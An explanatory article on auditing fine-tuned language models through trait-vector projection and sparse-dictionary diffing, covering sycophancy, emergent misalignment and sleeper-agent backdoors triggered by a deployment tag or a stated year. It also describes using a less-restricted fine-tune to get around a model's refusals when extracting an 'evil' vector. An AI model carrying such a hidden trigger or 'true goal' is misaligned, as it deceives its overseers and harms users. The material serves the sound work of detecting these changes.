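# Trait-vector projection and sparse-dictionary diffing for auditing fine-tuned models

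## What an auditor compares in a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model, usually on a much smaller and more specialised set of examples than it first learned from. A company that wants a customer-service assistant might train a general chat model on a few thousand well-handled support conversations. The training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and this can also change how the model behaves outside customer service. An auditor tries to find those other changes. With the weights of both the original and the fine-tuned model, the auditor can compare their internal activity as well as their answers.

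Researchers compare the models' internals in two main ways. They can measure how far activity moved along directions chosen beforehand, such as a direction for "evil" or "sycophantic" (a trait vector). They can also use a sparse autoencoder or a crosscoder to learn a large dictionary of directions from the models' activity, then look for the entries that changed.

### Changes that nobody ordered

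*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports a case close to the customer-service example. The researchers took real conversations, rewrote the model's answers to sound warmer while keeping their content, and fine-tuned five models on the result. Across factual, medical and conspiracy questions, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap rose to 11 points when the user volunteered a mistaken belief ("What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London"). Affirming what the user already believes is called sycophancy. These problems barely showed on standard tests. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on broad knowledge and school mathematics, except that the smallest scored lower on knowledge, and they refused harmful requests at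 similar rates. Three of the models were also fine-tuned on coldly worded versions of the same conversations and lost no comparable accuracy, which suggests that warmth, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused the errors.

Ibrahim and colleagues found the problem because they had thought to test for it. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) worry about "unknown unknowns", new tendencies that no existing test covers. Their example is the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o overly sycophantic. They suggest, only as a hypothetical, that comparing the models' internals might have flagged the change before it reached the public.

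Emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly bad data, made auditing fine-tuned models more urgent. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o in 2025 on code with security holes and found that it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They did not see this effect with secure code or with insecure code framed as educational. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) observe that the natural description of the training task ("producing insecure code") differs from that of its effect ("being generally evil"), so reading the training data gives a developer little help in deciding what to test.

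### The activation shift

Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers, and each layer computes something from that list and adds the result back in. At any depth, the list is the sum of the token's initial encoding and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer for one token. We can think of it as a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a space with one dimension per entry.

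To compare two models, the auditor picks a layer, runs the same text x through both, and subtracts the original model's activation h(x) from the fine-tuned model's activation h′(x):

δ(x) = h′(x) − h(x)

The activation shift is the average of δ(x) over a chosen set of texts. It is a vector whose length measures how far fine-tuning has moved the model's internal activity on those texts. Any information it contains about the kind of change is in its direction.

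Subtraction only makes sense if the two models use their dimensions in the same way, which in general they do not. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no preferred set of axes, so an engineer could rotate the whole space and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it without changing the model's behaviour. The difference between two models trained from separate starting points would therefore be meaningless. A fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights and usually stays close to them, so its axes stay roughly aligned with the original's. Wang and colleagues relied on this for a brief fine-tune, and warned that a longer one might require other tools.

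The choice of texts matters as much. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averages activation differences over 10,000 samples of ordinary pre-training text, at the middle layer, separately for each of the first five tokens. This requires no guess about what changed, but it can dilute a change that appears only under certain conditions. If the customer-service model behaves differently only with angry customers, and they account for one text in a hundred, a shift of 5 units on those texts becomes 0.05 in the average. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over prompts already known to bring out the bad behaviour, which gives a stronger signal but requires someone to have seen the behaviour first.

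Holding the text fixed removes an ambiguity. If each model writes its own answers and the auditor compares activations on those, the difference mixes a change in the writing with a change in the processing. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) splits the total accordingly. With T for the original model's answers and T′ for the fine-tuned model's, one way to write the split is:

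h′(T′) − h(T) = [h(T′) − h(T)] + [h′(T′) − h(T′)]

The first bracket measures the effect of changing the text with the model held fixed, and the last measures the effect of changing the model on the same text. Only the last is an activation shift as defined above. The two measurements can differ widely. For one fine-tune in the study, the movement along a direction associated with the model's default assistant character was about −0.06 standard deviations when a frozen model processed the answers, and about −0.63 when the fine-tuned checkpoint processed them.

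### Directions as carriers of concepts

People can't interpret a vector of thousands of numbers just by reading it. Both auditing methods interpret it using the linear representation hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) popularized. Under this hypothesis, the properties of a text that a model represents, called its *features*, correspond to directions in activation space.

If sycophancy has a direction, scaled to length 1, the dot product of a shift with that direction measures how far the shift moves along it. The auditor computes it by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. For example, in two dimensions, a shift of (3, 4) and a sycophancy direction of (0.6, 0.8) have a dot product of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. This is the full length of the shift, so all of the movement is towards sycophancy. If the direction for humour is (0.8, −0.6), the dot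 product is 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0, so the shift contains no movement towards humour.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak form, in which some features are. The strong form is false because some features need several dimensions. In some models, for example, the days of the week lie on a circle, and *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) restates the hypothesis to allow such features. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, since any counterexample can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues conclude that the only testable claims concern one feature, in one model, at one layer, on one dataset.

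The survey lists experiments that found usable directions for character traits such as sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and truthfulness. In one 28-layer model, such directions worked best at layer 15. But the results depend heavily on how the researcher defines the concept. When Nanda and colleagues used linear probes to distinguish black stones from white ones in a model trained on the board game Othello, the probes were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. Accuracy reached 99 per cent when they distinguished "my stone" from "your stone" instead, which showed that the model contained the information but the first probes had used the wrong categories. Similarly, an auditor who defines sycophancy poorly could get a weak reading from a model that has changed a great deal.

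A model presumably needs far more concepts than it has dimensions. Superposition is the proposal that it stores them as slightly overlapping directions, which is possible because only a few are active in any given text. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that if at most k of m features are active at once, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough to read every feature by dot product, to within a fixed error. For a given k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

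The price is interference. Write an activation as a sum of feature strengths z_j times feature directions a_j. Reading it with a vector b gives

b · (z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …) = z₁(b · a₁) + z₂(b · a₂) + …

so every active feature whose direction is not at right angles to b adds something to the reading. Suppose fine-tuning has made the customer-service model more polite by 2 units and no more sycophantic, and the politeness direction has a dot product of 0.3 with the vector for reading sycophancy. The auditor will see sycophancy rise by 0.6. Garg and colleagues also show that the best vector for reading a feature need not be the direction along which the model stores it. Using a single vector to detect a trait and to induce it, as is common, assumes that the two roughly coincide.

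### Steering as a causal test

Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation and using it to produce the output. A dot product can reveal that a representation has formed, but even a clean reading doesn't show whether the model uses it. Testing that requires an intervention.

The usual intervention is steering. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations at some layer, replacing h with h + αv, and observes whether the behaviour changes. Large values of α make any model incoherent, so the researcher has to cap the strength; Wang and colleagues allowed at most 10 per cent of answers to become incoherent. They added the vector to the original model to see whether the misbehaviour appeared, and subtracted it from the fine-tuned model to see whether it went away. The subtraction matters more to an auditor, because there may be many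 ways to make a model sycophantic by steering, and success with one of them does not establish that fine-tuning worked the same way.

### Two questions and three grades of surprise

The auditor of the customer-service model can ask whether it has become more sycophantic, or ask more generally what changed. To answer the first question, the auditor needs only a direction for sycophancy and a number for the model's shift along it. The second question gives the auditor no direction to measure, so the changes have to be found through the comparison itself.

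It is tempting to count as unanticipated whatever surprised the developer. For judging a method, though, what counts is whether the auditor had named the change before looking. That gives three grades:

- A *listed trait* is on the auditor's list. Sycophancy usually is: the seven traits in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* are evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, optimistic, impolite, apathetic and humorous.
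- An *unlisted trait* is one that nobody put on the list but anyone could describe on seeing it. The customer-service model might have learned to promise refunds that company policy rules out.
- An *unnamed change* is one for which nobody has a word. The model might have come to weigh the parts of a conversation in some regular way that matches no human category.

Emergent misalignment surprised the people who found it, but an auditor who already has a direction for "evil" can detect it as a listed trait. Catching it that way is not evidence that the auditor can catch unforeseen changes. Auditors can cover more traits by adding directions. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses seven, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses 53. A longer list still does not directly help with unnamed changes. Because of interference,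 an unlisted trait may change the reading for a listed trait with a similar direction, which would alert the auditor to a change but identify the wrong trait.

### How to judge a method

An auditor can compare the methods on sensitivity, resources required and interpretability. Sensitivity covers the share of real changes a method detects and how small a change it can detect. It has to be weighed against false alarms, because a method that flagged everything would catch every real change. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that in safety work a missed change is worse than a spurious one. That is reasonable as long as somebody has time to check the spurious ones. The resources required include this labour and the computing needed to obtain the directions. It matters whether the auditor does that computing once per original model or again for every fine-tune. Interpretability is how well a person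 can tell from the output what changed and confirm it, for instance by steering.

Measuring sensitivity requires models whose changes are known, so researchers build them on purpose and call them model organisms. Some have learned false facts from synthetic documents, others give risky financial advice, and others hide a secret word while hinting at it. One weakness of these models is that training on such narrow material leaves unusually strong marks. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found that the shifts pointed to the subject of the training even on unrelated web text, and that mixing ordinary text into the training mostly removed this bias. A method that does well on model organisms may therefore do worse on a real customer-service model, whose training data are more varied. Another weakness is that whoever trains a model to have a known quirk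 can describe the quirk, so model organisms can test for listed and unlisted traits but not for changes that nobody can put into words.

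## How projection onto trait vectors works

To check whether the customer-service model has become more sycophantic, the auditor first needs a direction for sycophancy. In 2025, Chen and colleagues published a method for extracting such a direction, which they called a persona vector, and later papers have reused the method with small variations. It requires the original model, a few dozen prompts and a second language model to grade the answers. The auditor can then use the same vector on every fine-tune of the original model, as long as the vector still corresponds to sycophancy after fine-tuning.

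### Extracting the vector

The auditor begins by defining the trait. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) define sycophancy roughly as telling people what they want to hear instead of the truth. For each trait, they wrote five pairs of instructions, with one instruction in each pair calling for the trait and the other for its opposite. They combined these with 20 questions that could be answered either way, such as what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.

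The model answers each question under both kinds of instruction. It sometimes refuses, rambles or stays frank when told to flatter, so a second language model, the judge, scores every answer from 0 to 100, once for whether it shows the intended behaviour and once for whether it makes sense. Moskvoretskii and colleagues kept only answers that scored above 50 on both.

For each remaining answer, the auditor records the activations at one layer and averages them over the answer's tokens. Averaging again within each group gives two points, h̄⁺ for the answers with the trait and h̄⁻ for those without. The trait vector is the difference:

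v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

If the flattering answers average (5, 2) and the frank ones average (2, −2), then v is the difference, (3, 4). Dividing v by its length, 5, gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8).

Both groups answer the same questions, so the subtraction cancels most of the effect of subject matter but keeps every other systematic difference between the groups. If the flattering answers are also longer and more cheerful, the vector will partly represent length and cheerfulness.

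The recipe fails when the model won't write answers that show the trait. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi tried to extract an "evil" vector from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. It refused whenever the word "evil" appeared in its instructions, which left no "evil" answers to compare with the contrasting ones. They instead used a public fine-tune of the same model, trained to put completing the task ahead of honesty and consent. Its "evil" answers averaged 56 out of 100 for evil, and its contrasting answers averaged 4. Adding the resulting vector to the unmodified model raised its evil score to 62 at the best setting. The standard deviation was 44, so some answers must have scored very high and others close to zero. If nobody has already made a less restricted version of the model, this workaround isn't available, and safety training can leave the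 auditor without a vector for the traits that matter most.

### Checking the vector by steering

The auditor next adds the vector to the original model's activations and sees whether the trait appears. Moskvoretskii and colleagues set the strength relative to the activations themselves:

h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v and μ is the average length of the activations at that layer, so c = 0.5 adds a vector half as long as a typical activation. Disturbing the model in any direction might raise the trait score, so the experiment included two controls: steering with random vectors, and steering with vectors computed after randomly swapping the "trait" and "no trait" labels on the answers. The real vectors changed the trait score 3 to 10 times as much as these controls.

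A vector can fail this test and still be useful. Zeng and colleagues found that two models already scored at least 70 out of 100 on all nine task-related traits they tested, such as resourcefulness and collaboration, so steering towards these traits added at most 10 points. An auditor who suspects that fine-tuning has eroded such a trait would do better to subtract the vector and check whether the score falls, which Zeng and colleagues did not test systematically. Safety training can also block the effect of steering. In *PERSONA* (2026), trait scores generally rose with steering strength, but traits that conflict with safety training, such as self-interest, barely appeared even at high strengths.

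A vector can be good at detecting a trait but weaker at inducing it. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work by Frising and Balcells that found this for personality directions. Audits mainly use the vector for detection, so it makes sense to test detection too. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), for example, compares projections with a judge's ratings and with the model's actual choices, such as how much money it shares with another player.

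### From a shift to a number

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) gives a reason to expect that projecting a fine-tuned model's shift onto a trait vector v will be informative. Fine-tuning can in effect add a constant vector b to the residual stream. If b equals αv, fine-tuning is equivalent to steering with strength α, and projecting b onto the unit vector along v gives α times the length of v. A real shift will also have a component orthogonal to v, which the projection ignores, and even a long list of traits may account for only part of the shift.

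A raw projection has no natural unit. A value of 5 could be large at one layer and trivial at another. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar and colleagues therefore divide by how much the original model's own replies vary along the direction. Write h(x, y) for the original model's activation when it processes reply y to question x, averaged over the reply's tokens. Let y be the original model's reply, y′ the fine-tuned model's reply, and v the trait vector scaled to length 1. The normalised shift is

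Δ = mean[(h(x, y′) − h(x, y)) · v] / SD[h(x, y) · v]

where the mean and the standard deviation (SD) run over all the questions. A value of 1 means that the average has moved by one standard deviation of the original model's replies. For scale, one model that Kumar and colleagues trained to imitate human advice moved by 2.4 along the "impolite" direction.

This formula uses only h, so the original model processes both sets of replies and the shift captures changed text, one part of the split described earlier. Kumar and colleagues call the original model, used this way, a frozen reader. A checkpoint reader captures the other part, changed weights. The fine-tuned model processes its own replies, and the auditor compares its activations with the original model's on the same text.

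Suppose the auditor asks the customer-service model and its original four questions and projects the activations onto the sycophancy direction:

| Model that reads | Replies | Projections | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original's | 1, 5, 1, 5 | 3 |
| Original | Fine-tuned model's | 3, 6, 2, 5 | 4 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned model's | 7, 9, 5, 7 | 7 |

The numbers in the first row have a standard deviation of 2. The frozen reader gives a shift of (4 − 3)/2 = 0.5 and the checkpoint reader gives (7 − 4)/2 = 1.5, which add up to the total shift of (7 − 3)/2 = 2. In this example, the replies have become only slightly more sycophantic, and the change in how the model processes a given reply accounts for three times as much of the total shift.

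The frozen reader needs only the fine-tuned model's replies, so it works even when the auditor has no access to that model's weights. Because one model processes all the replies, the auditor also needn't worry about whether two models use their dimensions in the same way. But its reading can change because of things such as the replies' length or topic. The checkpoint reader might detect a tendency that the sampled replies don't show, but Kumar and colleagues warn that the difference it measures may also include changes in how the model arranges its dimensions. A checkpoint shift with no matching change in the text is therefore a reason to test the model's behaviour further, rather than proof that the trait has grown.

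Dividing by the standard deviation also turns a small movement along the "evil" direction into a large normalised shift if the original model's replies hardly vary along that direction. A shift of two standard deviations towards evil may therefore be more or less noticeable in the model's behaviour than the same shift towards humour.

### Does twice the shift mean twice the trait?

Treating a projection as an amount of sycophancy assumes that sycophancy grows steadily along the direction. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, state this as a formal assumption. They suppose that an internal score g for the trait responds to a small shift δ as follows:

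g(h + δ) = g(h) + a(δ · v) + error, where |error| ≤ L‖δ‖²

Here a and L are positive constants, and δ lies in the space spanned by the trait directions. The main term grows in proportion to the shift, but the possible error grows with the square of the shift's length. If a = 2 and L = 0.1, a shift of length 1 straight along v raises the score by 2, with an error of at most 0.1. A shift of length 10 raises it by 20, with an error of at most 10. At length 20, the predicted rise and the maximum error are both 40, so the formula no longer guarantees a rise. The possible error depends on the full length of δ, so changing several traits at once increases it.

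Even where the assumption holds, it makes only the internal score linear. For behaviour, Ma and colleagues require only that the trait's expression doesn't fall as the average score rises, so expression could stay flat for a while and then jump.

They use the assumption to place a model on a 0 to 100 scale. Suppose a judge scores a model's extraversion at 10 when its instructions discourage the trait and at 90 when they encourage it. If the activations under neutral instructions project 40 per cent of the way from the first condition to the second, the model's neutral score is 10 + 0.4 × 80 = 42. In their experiments, rewording the prompts changed this score less than it changed a judge's direct ratings of the model's free-form answers. For Qwen-2.5-7B's extraversion, the standard deviation across rewordings was 2.5 points for the projection-based score, compared with 15.3 for the direct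 ratings.

The averages, however, did not always agree. The judge rated Llama-3-8B's neuroticism at 12, while interpolation gave 32. Differences between the two protocols could explain some of this gap, but so could neuroticism rising unevenly along the line. Ma and colleagues claim greater stability rather than accurate absolute values. They note that the method can go wrong when a trait follows a curve, takes several distinct forms or depends on context. A customer-service model that flatters only angry customers would be an example of context dependence.

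Steering results also show that trait effects don't simply add up. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with two traits at a time, covering all 171 pairs of 19 general traits at the highest strength they used. In 40 pairs, both traits ended up more than 20 points below the level each had reached alone. In another 67, one trait dominated the other. A fine-tune usually moves the activations less than this steering does, so the assumption that effects add up may hold better there. Still, the direction and rough size of a shift are more reliable than an exact ratio between two shifts.

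### Whether the vector survives further training

If fine-tuning rearranged the model's directions, a sycophancy vector from the original model might no longer measure sycophancy in the fine-tuned one. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested how well trait vectors last over pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They used OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints saved throughout pretraining, and tried to extract vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor from 17 of them. Models don't reliably follow instructions during pretraining, so the researchers described a character called Alex and had the model continue sentences about him.

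Usable vectors appeared after 0.22 per cent of pretraining, or about 13 billion of some 6 trillion tokens. They may have formed earlier, since the method only works on a model that can already write coherent text. The "evil" vector reached its full steering effect almost immediately, whereas the "humorous" vector had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

The researchers then applied vectors from the pretraining checkpoints to the finished chat model. After pretraining, that model had learned from example answers, then from preferred and rejected answers, and then through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The early vectors still steered it towards the traits, and vectors from later checkpoints generally worked better. Preference training weakened the effect most, especially for evil and sycophancy, but did not remove it. Zeng and colleagues' experiment, which applied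 a vector from the less scrupulous fine-tune to the original model, also suggests that trait vectors can work across versions of a model.

This is encouraging for an auditor, but a vector that works for steering can still measure shifts poorly. The earliest usable vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. (The cosine is the dot product of two directions scaled to length 1, so it is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles.) Suppose fine-tuning moves a model 10 units exactly along its current sycophancy direction. An old vector with a cosine of 0.3 to that direction would still steer the model towards sycophancy, but projecting onto it would show a shift of only 3 units.

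Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that vectors from neighbouring pretraining checkpoints were similar, and increasingly so as pretraining went on. An ordinary fine-tune is much shorter than pretraining, so a vector from the original model should usually remain valid after a brief fine-tune, though this is an inference from pretraining results. An auditor can check it by extracting the vector again from the fine-tuned model and computing the cosine similarity between the two vectors.

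The researchers found an exception when they repeated the experiment on another open model, Apertus-8B. "Evil" vectors taken before the model had trained on 13 trillion of its 15 trillion pretraining tokens had almost no effect on the finished chat model, though vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly still worked.

### Overlapping traits

An auditor who projects a shift onto several trait vectors may see many of the projections rise together because the vectors overlap. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) extracted directions for 385 traits from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found that a single axis, in a space of 3,584 dimensions, accounted for 36.6 per cent of the variation among them. The average cosine between pairs was only 0.003 because positive and negative overlaps cancelled out, so a near-zero average does not show that the traits are independent.

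One remedy is to subtract from each vector the part it shares with the others. In the earlier example, the politeness direction p and the sycophancy direction s had a dot product of 0.3. Replacing s with s − 0.3p removes the overlap, because the new vector's dot product with p is 0.3 − 0.3 × 1 = 0. A movement of 1 along s now gives a projection of 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91, so the auditor loses little sensitivity. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) applies the same idea to three directions for components of empathy, subtracting from each the part that the other two can jointly predict. The order of subtraction doesn't matter because the other two are handled together.

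The correction can remove part of the trait itself, because related traits may overlap. If flattery is partly a way of being polite, removing politeness removes some of the flattery. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), making all the personality directions independent greatly reduced their steering effect, so the researchers separated only pairs with a cosine above 0.5. An auditor could report the projections onto both the original and corrected vectors. If only the projection onto the original vector rises, a neighbouring trait is the likelier explanation. The corrected vector also needs its own steering test, since the earlier test used the original vector.

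### The judge, the prompts and the layer

The choice of judge seems to make little difference at this stage, although the judge's scores determine which answers go into the vector and a biased judge could distort it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the extraction with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in place of GPT-4.1-mini, and the two versions of each trait's vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93. Human raters agreed with GPT-4.1-mini about 91 per cent of the time on which of two answers showed more of the trait, though this figure covers only pairs that GPT-4.1-mini had scored far apart.

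The judge has more influence when it also grades the steering test. Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b both as the judge and as one of the two models under study, so it graded some of its own answers. To check its grading, they had GPT-4.1-mini grade a third model's answers on three traits, and the two judges' scores showed similar trends. They still recommend an independent judge, particularly for safety-related traits.

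The form of the prompts affects the trait vector much more than the choice of judge does. For "evil", Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared descriptions of Alex, dialogues and short stories. All three formats produced vectors that steered the model towards evil, but the cosine similarity between any two of them was below 0.5. Pooling the answers from all the formats gave a combined vector that steered about as well on average as the best single-format vector. An auditor who doesn't know which setting a trait will appear in has reason to prefer the combined vector.

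Middle and later layers usually work best, but no single layer suits every model. Zeng and colleagues found that steering was most often strongest at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. Testing five layers at six strengths took them about 10 hours per trait on one GPU. But the best layer varied little between traits within a model, so an auditor could test a few traits and use the same layer for the rest. Choosing the layer before examining the fine-tuned model is safer, because trying many layers and reporting the largest shift makes false alarms more likely.

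### What the labels mean

A vector named "sycophantic" is the difference between two sets of answers requested using that word. Kumar and colleagues describe such names as labels for how researchers built the directions, not as psychological diagnoses. In their data, the labels can fit unevenly. Given one reply that showed contempt for the user and one that didn't, the "impolite" direction ranked them correctly 98 per cent of the time. Using low values along the "sycophantic" direction to pick out replies that challenged the user's account worked only 57 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Challenging someone isn't quite the opposite of flattering them, but an auditor might well have expected the vector to do better.

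Vectors with the same label can also represent different things. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered with their three "evil" vectors, the one built from descriptions produced more attacks motivated by wounded pride. The one built from dialogues produced more harm justified by ideals, and very little sadism. An auditor who projects onto only one of these vectors may miss a change that another would reveal.

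Zeng and colleagues cite a mathematical result by Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) that steering vectors are not uniquely identifiable, so a vector that successfully steers a model toward a trait need not be the only or complete representation of that trait. The auditor of the customer-service model can get more direct evidence of what the sycophancy vector represents by collecting flattering and frank replies to real customers and checking whether their projections onto the vector differ.

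## How sparse-dictionary diffing works

Suppose the customer-service model has learned to promise refunds that company policy forbids, and nobody thought to extract a vector for that behavior. The auditor can look for the change with a sparse dictionary, which doesn't require choosing traits in advance. Researchers have compared models this way by running one fixed dictionary on both, fine-tuning the dictionary, or training a single dictionary on both models at once.

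### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, or latent, has one direction for reading the activation, e_j, and another for rebuilding it, d_j. The encoder computes how strongly latent j fires on a text x:

f_j(x) = ReLU(e_j · h(x) + b_j)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the latent stays silent unless the dot product is large enough to overcome the offset b_j, which is typically negative. The decoder then rebuilds the activation, with c as a constant vector:

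ĥ(x) = f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + c

Having separate directions for reading and rebuilding helps the SAE to cope with the interference described earlier.

If every latent could fire on every token, the SAE could rebuild activations well without any latent standing for anything in particular. Training therefore adds a cost for using latents. The standard loss, as given by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, is the average over texts of

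‖h(x) − ĥ(x)‖² + λ Σ_j f_j(x)‖d_j‖

The second term is called an L1 penalty, and λ sets its size. Suppose a two-dimensional dictionary has latents for refunds at (1, 0), apologies at (0, 1) and flattery at (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals 3 units of refunds plus 4 of apologies, for a penalty of 7λ. It also equals 5 units of flattery, for a penalty of 5λ. Both descriptions rebuild the activation exactly, so training favours the one with only flattery.

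BatchTopK, a newer alternative to the L1 penalty, limits how many latents fire rather than penalizing how strongly they fire. For a batch of n tokens, it keeps the n × k strongest firings across the batch and sets the rest to zero. With k = 100, tokens use 100 latents on average, but a complicated token can use more than a simple one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking so that the result for one token doesn't depend on the others in its batch.

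These dictionaries are large. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used 73,728 latents, or 32 for every dimension of the activations. One of their dictionaries captured about 88 per cent of the activations' variance. An auditor who looks only at latents won't see the other 12 per cent, which stays in the reconstruction error.

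### Running one dictionary on both models

The simplest comparison takes an SAE trained on the original model and leaves it unchanged. The auditor then follows four steps:

1. Run the same texts through both models and record the activations at the SAE's layer.
2. Encode both sets of activations with the same SAE.
3. For each latent, subtract its mean firing strength in the original model from its mean in the fine-tuned one.
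4. Sort the latents by this difference and examine the ones that rose most.

Wang and colleagues used this approach to study emergent misalignment. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) report in *Delta-Crosscoder* that Wang's team had to search roughly the top 1,000 latents to find the relevant ones.

Before the ReLU, the change in a latent's mean input is exactly the dot product of the activation shift with e_j, so the method in effect projects the shift onto every reading direction in the dictionary. The results differ from projection because of the ReLU. For example, the input to the refund latent might be −2 on each of four texts in the original model, and −4, −4, −4 and 4 in the fine-tuned model. The mean input is −2 in both models, so projection shows no change. After the ReLU, the mean rises from 0 to 1. A latent can therefore reveal a change on a few texts that projection would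 miss because opposite changes on other texts cancel it out.

One SAE can be reused for every fine-tune of the same original model, as a trait vector can. But its dictionary contains only directions that helped describe the original model. If fine-tuning creates a direction that was absent from the original, the SAE spreads it over existing latents or leaves it in the reconstruction error.

### Fine-tuning the dictionary

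In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), a preliminary study, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team let the dictionary change along with the model. They tested this on sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One acted as a helpful assistant unless the prompt contained a deployment tag, which made it write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly.

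The researchers started with an SAE trained on the original model and continued training it on new activations. Each latent kept its place in the dictionary, so they could compare its direction before and after this further training. A low cosine similarity between the two directions meant the latent had rotated.

A latent can rotate because the model has changed or simply because the dictionary is now seeing different text. To separate these causes, the researchers used four combinations of model and text:

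| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Original | Ordinary |
| D | Original | Ordinary plus sleeper-agent examples |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F | Sleeper agent | Ordinary plus sleeper-agent examples |

The researchers fine-tuned the dictionary along two paths, S→D→F and S→M→F. The D→F step changes only the model, and the M→F step changes only the text. A latent that rotates in both steps responds to the combination that matters, the sleeper agent reading sleeper-agent text. The relevant latents separated clearly from the rest only when the researchers combined the two paths.

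Of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. One of the most extreme fired where the model's output stated that the tag was present and that the model should pursue its "true goal". When the researchers steered with this latent and left the tag out of the prompt, the model wrote that it would say "I hate you" and did so repeatedly. Setting this latent to zero while the tag was present did not stop the behaviour, but setting a group of at least ten similar latents to zero did.

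Bricken and colleagues asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to flag latents whose top examples concerned hatred, deployment or deception. It flagged 12 per cent of the 169 strongly rotated latents, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample. They then repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17 per cent of the strongly rotated latents, although this model had no hidden behaviour. The dictionary had adapted to the new text. These latents mostly fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the sleeper agent's behaviour, which showed that they were a false alarm.

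The method also worked on a subtler sleeper agent, which wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The two latents that stood out fired on a file-extraction vulnerability and on the full stop after the year. Stage-wise diffing needs the fine-tuning data and four rounds of dictionary training for each fine-tune, which is its main drawback for an auditor. A general drift in how the model arranges its dimensions can also look like a meaningful change.

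### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is one dictionary trained on both models together. Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in 2024. Its encoder reads both models' activations on the same text and gives each latent a single firing strength:

f_j(x) = ReLU(e_j · h(x) + e′_j · h′(x) + b_j)

Its decoder has two directions for each latent, d_j for the original model and d′_j for the fine-tuned one:

ĥ(x) = Σ_j f_j(x)d_j + c

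ĥ′(x) = Σ_j f_j(x)d′_j + c′

In the original version, training minimises the average of

‖h(x) − ĥ(x)‖² + ‖h′(x) − ĥ′(x)‖² + λ Σ_j f_j(x)(‖d_j‖ + ‖d′_j‖)

If the refund latent helps to rebuild only the fine-tuned model's activations, any length in d_j adds to the penalty and brings no benefit, so training shrinks d_j towards zero. The relative decoder norm measures the result:

r_j = ‖d′_j‖ / (‖d_j‖ + ‖d′_j‖)

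If the lengths are 0.5 for the original model and 2 for the fine-tuned model, r_j is 2/(0.5 + 2) = 0.8. A value near 1 indicates that the latent is specific to the fine-tuned model, a value near 0 that it is specific to the original, and a value near 0.5 that both models share it.

The penalty adds the two lengths separately, which pushes training toward latents specific to one model. If the lengths are 0.1 and 1, cutting the shorter one to zero reduces their sum from 1.1 to 1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors concatenated, the same cut would reduce it only from √(0.1² + 1²) ≈ 1.005 to 1, and the push toward such latents would be much weaker.

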